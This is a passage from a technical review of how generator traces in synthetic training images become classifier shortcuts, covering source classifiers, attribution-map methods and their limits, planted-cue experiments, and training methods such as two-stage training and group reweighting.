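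They trained a separate source classifier for each combination, using 45,000 real images and 45,000 from one generator. Most were ResNet-18 networks, with a smaller network for CIFAR-10's tiny images. They measured each classifier's recall on real images, images from its training generator and images from other generators. The table also includes a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image, and a classifier trained on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, instead of on the images themselves.

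| Image collection | Real images | Training generator | Other generators | Other generators, vision transformer | Other generators, DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 98.36% | 92.96% | 22.85% | 51.68% | 84.87% |
| ImageNet | 95.33% | 91.07% | 14.42% | 24.26% | 72.91% |
| FFHQ (faces) | 99.32% | 99.49% | 0.03% | 15.17% | 77.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 96.53% | 31.03% | 48.82% | 70.41% |

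The standard classifiers recognised more than 90% of the images from the generator they had trained on, but few from other generators. For many pairs of generators, recall was close to zero, whereas random guessing would give about 50%. Ristori and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned to detect one generator's traces and label everything else real.

A "real" label from an existing source classifier is almost no evidence that data from an unfamiliar generator are free of traces. The classifiers trained on faces would flag an average of about 3 in 10,000 faces from such a generator as synthetic, compared with about 68 in 10,000 real photographs. A developer who receives data from an unfamiliar generator has to train a new classifier on images from that generator. Even a retrained version of a familiar generator may need a new check, since Pathak and Dufour found that separately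 trained copies of a generator have partly different traces.

The DINOv2 features offer a quicker first test, because classifiers trained on them recognised 70–85% of images from unfamiliar generators. But Ristori and colleagues found that these classifiers separated one generator's images less clearly from another's. If a different generator made each class, a task classifier could exploit the traces that distinguish the generators, and the quick test may miss them. All the generators in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and classifiers may transfer better or worse between newer ones.

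To make use of the maps, the researchers calculated integrated gradients for every pixel, ignored the signs and took the median over each image. They averaged these medians and rescaled the result to give a value *s*. Combining it with the source classifier's accuracy *a* gave each generator a score:

$$SAS=a+a^{100}(1-s)$$

A higher score is meant to indicate less realistic images. Because of the exponent of 100, the maps have little effect on the score unless accuracy is nearly perfect. At an accuracy of 0.99, the factor multiplying (1 − *s*) is 0.37, but at 0.95 it is 0.006.

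The researchers compared the score with human error, the share of images that people misjudged when asked if each was real or generated. A good score should have a correlation close to −1. The table also gives the correlation for a standard alternative, the distance between the DINOv2 features of real and generated images.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score using attribution maps | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.96 | −0.90 |
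| Distance between DINOv2 features | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |

The distance did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the new score did better on the other two collections, most clearly on faces. These correlations come from only 7 to 13 generators per collection. For ImageNet, which had 11, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.69 runs from about −0.91 to −0.15, so small differences between the measures mean little.

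Where classifiers transferred poorly to other generators, *s* tended to be higher for generators whose images fooled more people. A median stays low if the evidence is in a few bright spots, and rises if it covers more than half the image. The better generators may therefore have left fewer local errors and more widespread traces, though Ristori and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, searching the maps for a single telltale spot will work less well as generators improve.

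The strength of the correlations also depended on the attribution method. They were strong with integrated gradients and two other methods that score individual pixels, but weak with Grad-CAM and two related methods. Maps from the Grad-CAM group typically had only 7 × 7 cells, and they highlighted similar central areas whichever generator had made the images.

The score doesn't indicate whether a task classifier will use the traces as a shortcut, because it doesn't measure how they are linked to the label. A source classifier's maps are more useful for identifying possible shortcuts to test on the task classifier.

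### Grouping many maps

Checking maps one at a time is slow, and a person can miss a pattern that recurs in only some of them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced *spectral relevance analysis*, which groups the maps for a whole set of images. Ebert and colleagues later grouped word scores for a similar purpose when they found the ratings in film reviews.

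The analysis first makes a map for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score. The analysis then links similar maps and computes numbers called eigenvalues from the links. In the simplest version, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups. For six maps in two groups of three, with each map linked only to the other two in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Real groups are rarely so separate, so researchers look for a few values near zero followed by a large jump. A person then looks at some maps from each group to see what they have in common.

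The researchers applied this to an older type of image classifier that had learned to recognise horses from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The maps fell into four groups:

- a horse and its rider
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- a source tag, a line of text near the edge, in upright pictures
- the same kind of tag in wide pictures

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The tags had gone unnoticed in a widely used collection because people seldom look through thousands of pictures one by one.

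The method also found a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they examined maps for all 20 classes by hand. A deep network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the borders. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The cue came from the researchers' own processing of the files, much like the resizing differences that Chai and colleagues found between real and generated faces.

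A developer could sort the attribution maps of real and synthetic images of one class into groups by similarity, then check whether the groups follow the data source. If they do, the classifier depends on different areas in the two kinds of image. This could be because of a trace left by the generator, or because the generator usually puts the object in the centre. The method is best at finding cues that recur in the same place, such as a tag or a border. A badly drawn paw can appear anywhere, so maps that highlight it may look different and end up in different groups.

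### Testing a suspected cue

A group of similar maps suggests what a classifier might be using, and changing the picture can test this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier became much less confident that they showed horses. The deep network's output hardly changed, which fits its maps, where the horse and rider were highlighted. The researchers then added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, and the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Adding the tag is the more convincing test, because cutting it out damages the picture, which might lower the classifier's confidence for other reasons.

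A developer can follow the same steps with synthetic data, first making attribution maps of the task classifier for real and synthetic examples of every class. These should include correctly classified examples, since a shortcut often gives the right answer. Suppose the maps of a security-label classifier highlight the outer edge of synthetic scans of genuine labels, where the generator has left a faint ripple. The developer can then test whether the classifier treats the ripple as a sign of a genuine label. If it does, smoothing the ripple away should make it classify more of these scans as "tampered", and adding the ripple to real scans of tampered labels should make it classify more of them as "genuine".

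The developer next makes both changes and compares them with a harmless edit of the same kind. Suppose smoothing the edge changes the answer for 70 of 200 synthetic genuine scans, and smoothing an equally large area elsewhere changes 10. The developer then estimates that the ripple determines the answer in the difference, 60 scans or 30%. Without the comparison, the developer might attribute all 70 changes to the ripple, although some come from smoothing in general.

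The developer also needs to remove the old trace without adding a new one. Mandelli and colleagues' results suggest that even a small edit with a latent diffusion model leaves the decoder's trace across the whole picture, so it is safer to repaint a missing toe by hand. For a trace with no particular location, the developer can pass real images through the generator's decoder and check whether the classifier's predictions shift towards the class whose training images were synthetic. Decoding also weakens fine detail, so the developer should compare these predictions with those for real images that have had a similar amount of ordinary blurring.

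If the cue matters, the developer can change the training data or the training method. The developer should then repeat the edits on new images and score the classifier on a crossed test set. New maps aren't enough, because a map can look better while the classifier's errors stay the same. Sometimes the edits no longer change the classifier's predictions, but its accuracy still depends on whether class and source are paired as they were in training. The classifier has then probably switched to another trace, and the developer has to look for it with new maps.

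## Why attribution can miss a trace

An attribution map marks places in a picture, but a generator's fingerprint usually covers the whole picture, so each pixel holds only a tiny part of it. A classifier can therefore depend on the fingerprint as much as on the object, even when the map seems to show only the object.

### A checkerboard in a linear classifier

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weight *w*ᵢ for pixel value *x*ᵢ, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel the attribution *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. *Gradient times input*, a simpler method that multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, gives the same result.

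Suppose that an image of 128 × 128 pixels gets a score of 1. A core feature of 100 pixels contributes 0.5, and a faint checkerboard over all 16,384 pixels contributes the other 0.5. If each contribution is spread evenly, the attributions per pixel are

$$\frac{0.5}{100}=0.005\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.5}{16{,}384}\approx 0.00003$$

Removing either the core or the checkerboard would halve the score, but a core pixel gets about 164 times the attribution of a checkerboard pixel. If the map shows core pixels at the maximum brightness of 255, checkerboard pixels have a brightness of 1 or 2 and look black.

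The content of the picture makes the map more misleading still. Let *o*ᵢ be the brightness a pixel would have without the checkerboard. The checkerboard adds *a* to half the pixels and subtracts *a* from the others, so its value is *ac*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is +1 or −1. To detect it, the classifier needs weights that alternate in the same way, *bc*ᵢ. These weights produce the attribution

$$bc_i(o_i+ac_i)=ab+bc_io_i$$

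The term *ab* is the 0.00003 calculated above. The other term depends on the picture and changes sign from one pixel to the next. If the checkerboard has a strength of 2 brightness levels and the pixel has a brightness of 100, this term is 50 times as large as *ab*. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so its values nearly cancel when summed and hardly affect the score.

Positive and negative attributions don't cancel in a map that ignores signs, as many maps do. An object with a brightness of 200 then gets about ten times the attribution of a background with a brightness of 20. The map resembles the object, although the weights behind this part of it respond only to the checkerboard.

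A developer who keeps the signs of the attributions and adds up those outside the core feature will get about half the score. This shows that something outside the core feature matters, but not what it is. Rewriting the image as a sum of waves makes this clearer, because the checkerboard is a single wave, the one with the highest frequency in both directions, so one coefficient out of 16,384 receives the whole 0.5. The core feature is then harder to recognise than the checkerboard, because a small patch is spread over many waves.

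### Attribution by frequency and scale

Developers can calculate attributions for frequencies without retraining the classifier. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes DFT-LRP, which places an extra layer in front of a trained model. The layer turns a list of frequencies back into the ordinary signal, so the model's input and output stay the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score backwards, can then continue through the added layer and divide the score among the frequencies.

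DFT-LRP was designed for data such as sound, where a single point in time means little to a person. Its developers applied it to classifiers of audio and heart recordings and reported that it could reveal when a model was right for the wrong reason. *Explanation Space* (2024) objects that DFT-LRP works only with relevance propagation, and proposes a simpler change of representation that other attribution methods can use. DFT-LRP's developers say the layer it adds can also be combined with other methods.

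An ordinary frequency has no position in the picture. A wavelet, which is a short ripple, has both a position and a scale, so it can represent fine texture in one corner separately from fine texture in another. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, applied integrated gradients to wavelets. If *z* = *W*(*x*) is the wavelet version of an image, *z*₀ a baseline and *f*ᶜ the score for class *c*, the attributions are

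$$(z-z_0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f^c\big(W^{-1}(z_0+t(z-z_0))\big)}{\partial z}\,dt$$

An earlier method, in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023), masked parts of each image's wavelet transform and recorded how the model's output changed, much as RISE does with pixels. Unlike the gradient method, it needed many altered copies of each image.

With the simplest wavelets, the checkerboard in the linear example occupies 4,096 coefficients at the finest scale and none at any other. Each receives only 0.00012 of the score, so a wavelet heat map could look almost as blank as a pixel map, but the attributions for the finest scale add up to 0.5. Kasmi and colleagues calculated such totals for ImageNet photographs and averaged them over 1,000 explanations. An ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than did three networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading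 changes to their inputs. Standard training therefore seems to favour fine scales, which contain many generator traces but also natural textures such as fur and leaves.

To compare methods, Kasmi and colleagues added features to a blank input in order of importance, removed them from the full input in the same order, and measured the classifier's confidence each time. A good method should score high when features are added and low when they are removed. The wavelet method scored 0.447 for adding and 0.049 for removing, Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303, and integrated gradients on pixels scored 0.113 for both. Because the test images were photographs, these scores don't show how well the wavelet method would detect a generator's fingerprint. To test that, researchers could plant a fingerprint in one class, confirm that the classifier uses it, and check whether attribution rises at the fingerprint's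 frequencies.

### Planted cues in images

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023) that test scores may not reveal a spurious correlation if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers who plant the cue themselves know what a good attribution map should show.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background as cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared in only one class. The networks sorted the hand X-rays into five stages of development, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children shortly before puberty.

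The researchers then added each cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on a cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

They tested integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods. The plain gradient is the simplest, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. They compared each method's map with an ideal map that marked only the cue. On their scale of visual similarity, 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

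| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for those that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it.

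The blur is the planted cue most like a generator trace, because it covers a large area and consists of missing detail. According to the table, the maps hardly matched it. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives scores from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. The scores for the tag are roughly the same in both tables. The researchers don't explain why the blur scores differ, and they base their conclusions on the lower ones.

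Adebayo and colleagues also considered a developer who doesn't know about the cue and looks only at images without it. On clean hand X-rays, they compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of normal networks. The similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers concluded that the maps would not alert the developer. By their own scale most of the maps differed, but a developer with only one network has no normal maps to compare them with and may not recognise the difference as a fault. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations.

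Adebayo and colleagues studied how people use explanations by asking 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about spurious cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

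The only group to reject it had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the developer illustrates with example images. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, and it performed poorly on the blur even when the researchers tested for it. A related method, ACE, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. In the researchers' trial, the cutting step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

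### Planted words in text

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tested attribution methods on cues that should suit them, because each cue was one or two special tokens that did not otherwise occur in the texts. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token affected the label only if another token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

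The researchers added examples with these tokens to collections of film reviews and online comments, making each collection 20% larger. They then tested classifiers on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Classifiers trained on the enlarged collections were at least 99.7% accurate, which confirmed that they had learned the cues. Those trained on the original collections were right half the time, as expected from guessing.

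Each of the four attribution methods then ranked the tokens of a text by importance. The table shows the share of planted tokens that reached the top of the ranking in long film reviews, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network. The top means first place for a single token and the first two places for a pair. LIME, one of the methods, hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output.

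| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: with context | BERT: order | LSTM: one token | LSTM: with context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best for both networks. The size of the gradient worked very well for BERT but found only about half of the paired tokens for the LSTM. A method that worked on single tokens could also do poorly on pairs. On the LSTM, gradient times input scored 1.00 when the cue was a single token but 0.35 when it needed a second.

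Implementation details affected the scores as much as the choice of method did. The table's integrated gradients scores for BERT use a baseline of mask tokens. With a baseline of padding tokens, the score for a single planted token fell from 0.99 to 0.28. Averaging the components of a gradient instead of measuring its overall size reduced BERT's score from 0.99 to about 0.4. Each result comes from a single trained network, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

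The researchers limited the test to particular words because a person could hardly recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted tokens. A language model's style is even harder to recognise this way because it may consist of slight preferences spread over hundreds of words.

### Maps that follow the picture

A map can also highlight a cue simply because the cue is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the label. In another it was on half of each, and in a third it was absent.

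Networks that had learned to use the watermark scored an AUC of 0.92 on new photographs where it was split between the classes as in training, but 0.79 when it was equally common in both, so they were clearly relying on it. Clark and colleagues then made attribution maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and compared the average attribution in the watermark's area with the average for the whole image.

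The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever training set the network was trained on. For networks trained with a watermark, the table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained.

| Method | Watermark is in the test image | Watermark predicted the class in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
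| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Relevance propagation, ε version | 70% | 3% |
| Relevance propagation, αβ version | 67% | 3% |

Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the highest attribution of all. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar maps.

The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures stayed the same and the networks performed equally well, but two of the five methods now gave the bright watermark less attribution than the same area received without it. Integrated gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks. Multiplying by the pixel value could cause this, just as it made the bright object stand out in the linear example.

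A second experiment used a cue that covers the whole image, as a fingerprint does. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 pictures, half of animals and half of vehicles, then darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. The AUC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Yet for four of the five methods, the attribution given to lightness depended on how bright the test image was, not on whether the network had learned to use lightness. The exception, deconvolution, gave lightness more attribution in both darkened and lightened images, but only for networks that had learned the cue.

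Clark and colleagues use these results to question a well-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of a source tag in pictures of horses. They argue that relevance propagation might have highlighted the tag in any classifier. But in the horse study, the deep network's maps did not focus on the tag, so the maps did reflect some difference between the classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also confirmed by editing pictures that the older classifier relied on the tag. In addition, Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions. A signed map might have shown that the watermark counted towards "dog" only in networks that had learned the link.

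If attribution follows conspicuous features, it may miss a faint fingerprint. An attribution map might highlight a badly drawn paw with sharp edges whether or not the classifier uses it, and might not highlight a ripple of two brightness levels even if the classifier uses nothing else.

### Attribution on the background

Developers often take attribution on the object as a sign that a classifier is working properly, and attribution on the background as a sign that it relies on a shortcut. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-rendered traffic signs, which let them change one property at a time.

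The researchers made six datasets, each with 82 kinds of sign and 41,000 training images. In three of them, every sign stood in its most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Each group of three had one dataset with a fixed camera angle, one with moderate variation and one with high variation. They trained three types of network on each dataset and measured how much importance the background received.

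Sielemann and colleagues had reason to expect background attribution even without a shortcut. A network that uses a sign's shape has to find the boundary between the sign and the background, and tilting the sign may make its edges more informative. They concluded that background importance can reflect complex properties of the data and the task, not just how well a network has learned. A real link between a sign and its surroundings may also be legitimate evidence, since wildlife warnings stand mostly in the countryside.

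Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, also found that using the background and recognising the object can go together. Among the 32 networks they studied, more powerful ones were better at guessing the class from the background alone, and also better at recognising the object with the background removed or replaced by a random texture.

Attribution on the object doesn't show that a classifier ignores spurious features, either. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows a picture in which the map highlights a sofa, although the lakeside surroundings influenced the prediction. This may be partly because a network's features at one position contain information about other positions. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) examined networks that outline an object and name it. The researchers averaged each network's internal features over the object's pixels, then trained a simple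 classifier on these averages to predict the spurious attribute, such as the type of background behind a bird. When the attribute was strongly correlated with the class in training, a few components of the object's features were enough to predict it.

Grad-CAM makes its maps from features deep in the network, so a highlighted cell over a bird could contain information about the water around it. For synthetic images the problem is more basic, because the generator's fingerprint also covers the object. If a map highlights only the bird, the classifier may be recognising the bird, the generator's texture on its feathers, or both. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which trains networks to concentrate their attributions on the object, cautions that maps concentrated on the object don't by themselves show that a network relies less on the background.

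### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution maps can accept most of these results and still argue that developers can use the maps to decide what to test next, without treating them as proof. A false alarm then leads at worst to an unnecessary test. Researchers found the source tags in the horse pictures by looking at attribution maps.

Attribution works best for cues that are small, visible and always in the same place. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes an interpretable classifier that produces one summary picture for each disease. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and the text was clearly legible in the summary picture for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs, though they had not deliberately linked it to that condition. They suggested this happened because the two conditions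 often occur together.

For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to make attribution maps of images that contain the suspected cue, using the score for the class tied to that cue. If only the rare class has synthetic training images, this means mapping the rare-class score on synthetic images. Maps of real images, or of the common-class score, could miss the cue.

This defence works for false alarms, which lead to a test, but not for cues that never appear on the map, because a blank map gives a developer no reason to run one. For a faint trace that covers the whole picture, it is better to start by editing the image. In the linear example, deleting the checkerboard's single frequency lowers the score from 1 to about 0.5 and barely changes how the picture looks.

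## Training methods that reduce reliance on traces

Once an edit has shown that a classifier relies on a trace, the developer can change training to break the link between the data source G and the label, make the trace harder to detect, or discourage the classifier from using it. Balanced mixing weakens the link, but Theorem 1 of *From Fake to Real* shows that mixing can't remove it entirely when the real data are biased. The paper's own method avoids this problem by training on the real and synthetic data separately.

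### Synthetic images first, real images second

One method trains the network first on only synthetic images, with equal numbers of every combination of class and background, and then on only real photographs. All the images in each stage have the same source, so the source can't help predict the label. A generator might still give one class a slightly different texture from another, and the network could learn this from the synthetic images. But real photographs lack the texture, so relying on it doesn't help the network predict labels in the second stage.

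The researchers used ResNet-50 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts that named both the class and the background. The table shows results on real images from SpuCo Animals, averaged over all the bias strengths they tested.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, equal additions to every group | 48.9% | 76.8% |
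| Mixed, gaps filled | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real images, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic images, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

The network trained with equal additions and the one trained in two stages used the same numbers of real and synthetic images, so the gap between 48.9% and 72.6% is good evidence that separating the sources helps. The two-stage network also did better on synthetic test images, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% against 80.7%, even though it was trained on real photographs last. Reversing the stages lowered worst-group accuracy by 13 points but hardly changed the average. The researchers think a network trained on synthetic images last overfits to them.

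Classifiers were trained to recognise smiles in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, with smiling linked to gender. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images and 82.3% after pretraining on synthetic faces balanced by gender. Accuracy was 69.6% when the synthetic faces had the same imbalance as the real ones, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on balance. It was lower than with balanced faces, at 77.6%, when the prompts left out gender, probably because Stable Diffusion's own output is unbalanced. The method also worked with a vision transformer, which reached 82.8% with two-stage training and at most 64.9% with mixed training.

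The weak point of the two-stage method is its training on real photographs, where the original bias is still present and the network could relearn it. The researchers seem to have limited this risk by using low learning rates, which make each update move the network's parameters less. The rates they list go as low as 10⁻⁹. With Adam, the update procedure they used, 100,000 updates at that rate would change a parameter by only about 0.0001.

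To use this method, developers need to know which attribute causes the bias, and they need a generator that follows prompts for unusual combinations, which diffusion models sometimes fail to do. They also need real validation images of the rare groups to choose the learning rate. The researchers kept at least 10 per group, and in a group of 10, one image changes the accuracy by 10 percentage points.

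### Giving every group equal weight

Developers can also keep the sources mixed and change how much each image counts. *Resampling* draws examples from rare groups more often, so that every group is equally common in training. *GroupDRO* adjusts each group's weight during training, giving more weight to the groups where the network does worst. *Deep feature reweighting* trains a network in the usual way and then retrains only its final layer on a small balanced set.

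Researchers originally applied these methods to groups defined by class and background, but those groups aren't enough when the training data mixes real and synthetic images. For example, a developer might add 450 synthetic images to each of the four groups in the set of 2,000 bird photographs, then give the groups equal weight. Landbirds on land would then be 68% real (950 real images and 450 synthetic), while landbirds on water would be only 10% real (50 and 450). For waterbirds, the real share would be 10% on land and 68% on water. By weight, the real images with land backgrounds would still mostly show landbirds, but the synthetic ones would mostly show waterbirds.

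The table gives the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the bird, counting each image by its weight in training.

| Groups with equal weight | Background alone | Background and data source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Four: class and background | 50% | 78.9% |
| Eight: class, background and source | 50% | 50% |

Balancing four groups removes the background shortcut but strengthens the one that combines background and source, so the developer has to split each group by source, making eight. Only 100 real photographs show birds in unusual settings, and these then carry a quarter of the total weight, so the network may memorise them.

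Weighting can't balance groups that have no examples. If the developer had used synthetic images only for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, two of the eight groups would be empty. With equal weight on the other six, a rule based on background and source would still be right 67% of the time.

*From Fake to Real* averages these methods' results over its three image collections and all strengths of bias. For networks trained on mixed data with equal additions, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0%. Two-stage training reached 70.3% without reweighting. The researchers attribute the 1.3-point difference to the larger number of groups, which makes training harder when the rare groups have few examples.

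The two approaches can also be combined. When the network trains on real photographs alone, the developer needs only the original four groups, and adding resampling or GroupDRO then gained about three more points. Resampling and GroupDRO need the background label of every training image, while deep feature reweighting instead needs a balanced set of images for the final layer.

### Making the trace common to all images

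A classifier can't use the generator's trace to tell real images from synthetic ones if both carry it. A developer could try to add the trace to every real image by passing it through the generator's own encoder and decoder, which compress the image and then restore it. The developer could instead try to remove the trace from the synthetic images, but Wimmer and colleagues' attempts to do this failed.

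Researchers were reconstructing real images with autoencoders, networks that compress and restore images, before diffusion models were common. *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018) trained a network to learn about objects by distinguishing real pictures from ones that an autoencoder had deliberately damaged. The researchers passed the real pictures through the same autoencoder so that the classifier would recognise the damage rather than the decoder's patterns. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) instead used reconstruction to teach a detector the artifacts it leaves. The detector trained on real photographs and reconstructed copies of them, and could then recognise images from GANs with similar artifacts.

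Reconstructing images is useful for training only if it preserves the information the classifier needs. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2026) compared classifiers trained on original medical images with classifiers trained on reconstructions from five autoencoders. The table shows balanced accuracy for classifiers trained on the originals and on reconstructions from Flux.2, the autoencoder with the most accurate reconstructions overall.

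| Medical images | Originals | Flux.2 reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans, 13 findings | 0.255 | 0.242 |
| Skin lesions, 8 classes | 0.749 | 0.755 |
| Chest X-rays, 19 findings | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Heart ultrasound, 2 classes | 0.669 | 0.666 |

The differences are small, and the researchers report that they are not statistically significant (p = 0.375). But their test gives 0.375 for the four pairs in the table, and with four pairs the p-value can't fall below 0.125. If these were the pairs they compared, the test couldn't have detected a loss. The choice of autoencoder also matters. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell to 0.205 with MedVAE, a medical autoencoder that reconstructed them poorly. A developer who wants to match a particular generator's trace has to use that generator's autoencoder, even if its reconstructions are poor.

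In use, the classifier will also receive unreconstructed images. This mismatch with the training images may partly explain why training on altered photographs reduced accuracy in experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues. Developers can avoid the mismatch by reconstructing every incoming image, but this adds a step to each classification.

Even when real training images are passed through the generator's encoder and decoder, synthetic images may carry traces other than the decoder's. *DinoLizer* (2025) examines photographs in which a latent diffusion model has replaced one area. The whole picture passes through the encoder and decoder, but only the replaced area also contains artifacts of the diffusion process. The method trains a detector to classify areas as real, reconstructed or newly generated. A task classifier trained on reconstructed real images and synthetic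 ones could also learn to distinguish reconstructed content from generated content.

A stronger version would pass every image through the diffusion process as well. *Everything to the Synthetic* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did this with task classifiers, although it aimed to improve classification of photographs damaged by noise, blur or bad weather. Earlier methods used a diffusion model to clean such photographs before classifying them. The cleaned photographs looked normal, but classifiers trained on real images did badly on them. Guo and colleagues therefore generated 50,000 labelled images, passed them through the same diffusion model used for cleaning, and trained the classifier further on the results.

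| ConvNeXt-B, a standard image network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Damaged photographs, no cleaning | 45.6% |
| Damaged photographs, cleaned | 49.4% |
| Damaged photographs, cleaned, classifier retrained | 51.9% |
| Undamaged photographs, no processing | 83.9% |
| Undamaged photographs, processed | 65.1% |
| Undamaged photographs, processed, classifier retrained | 70.6% |

Retraining seems to have taught the networks mainly how the processed images look. Retraining ResNet-50 on only one image for each of the 1,000 classes raised its accuracy on damaged photographs from 29.7% to 31.9%, most of the gain it got from the full 50,000 images, which raised it to 32.5%. The gain also depended on matching the processing. A smaller ConvNeXt gained only 0.4 points when the labelled images came straight from the generator, but 2.8 points when they had also passed through the cleaning model. The two diffusion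 models evidently left different traces, even though they were trained on the same photographs.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed 13 points below the original even after retraining. Running a diffusion model on every incoming image is also slow. A developer with clean images would probably do better with the encoder and decoder alone.

None of these studies tested whether shared encoding reduces a classifier's reliance on an image's source as a shortcut. Dombrowski and colleagues did not mix real and synthetic images, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments the source did not predict the label. Researchers could test this by repeating Babu and colleagues' heart-scan experiment with every real scan reconstructed, and checking whether accuracy on the mismatched groups rises from near zero.

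### Discouraging use of the trace

General-purpose training methods might also make a classifier less likely to use a trace. *Mixup* blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) suggests that mixup may keep a classifier from memorising clues to an image's source, but does not test this. Mixup is unlikely to help when the source determines the label. If every untampered scan is real and every tampered scan is synthetic, a blend that is 30% tampered is also 30% synthetic, so the classifier can still predict the label from the strength of the trace.

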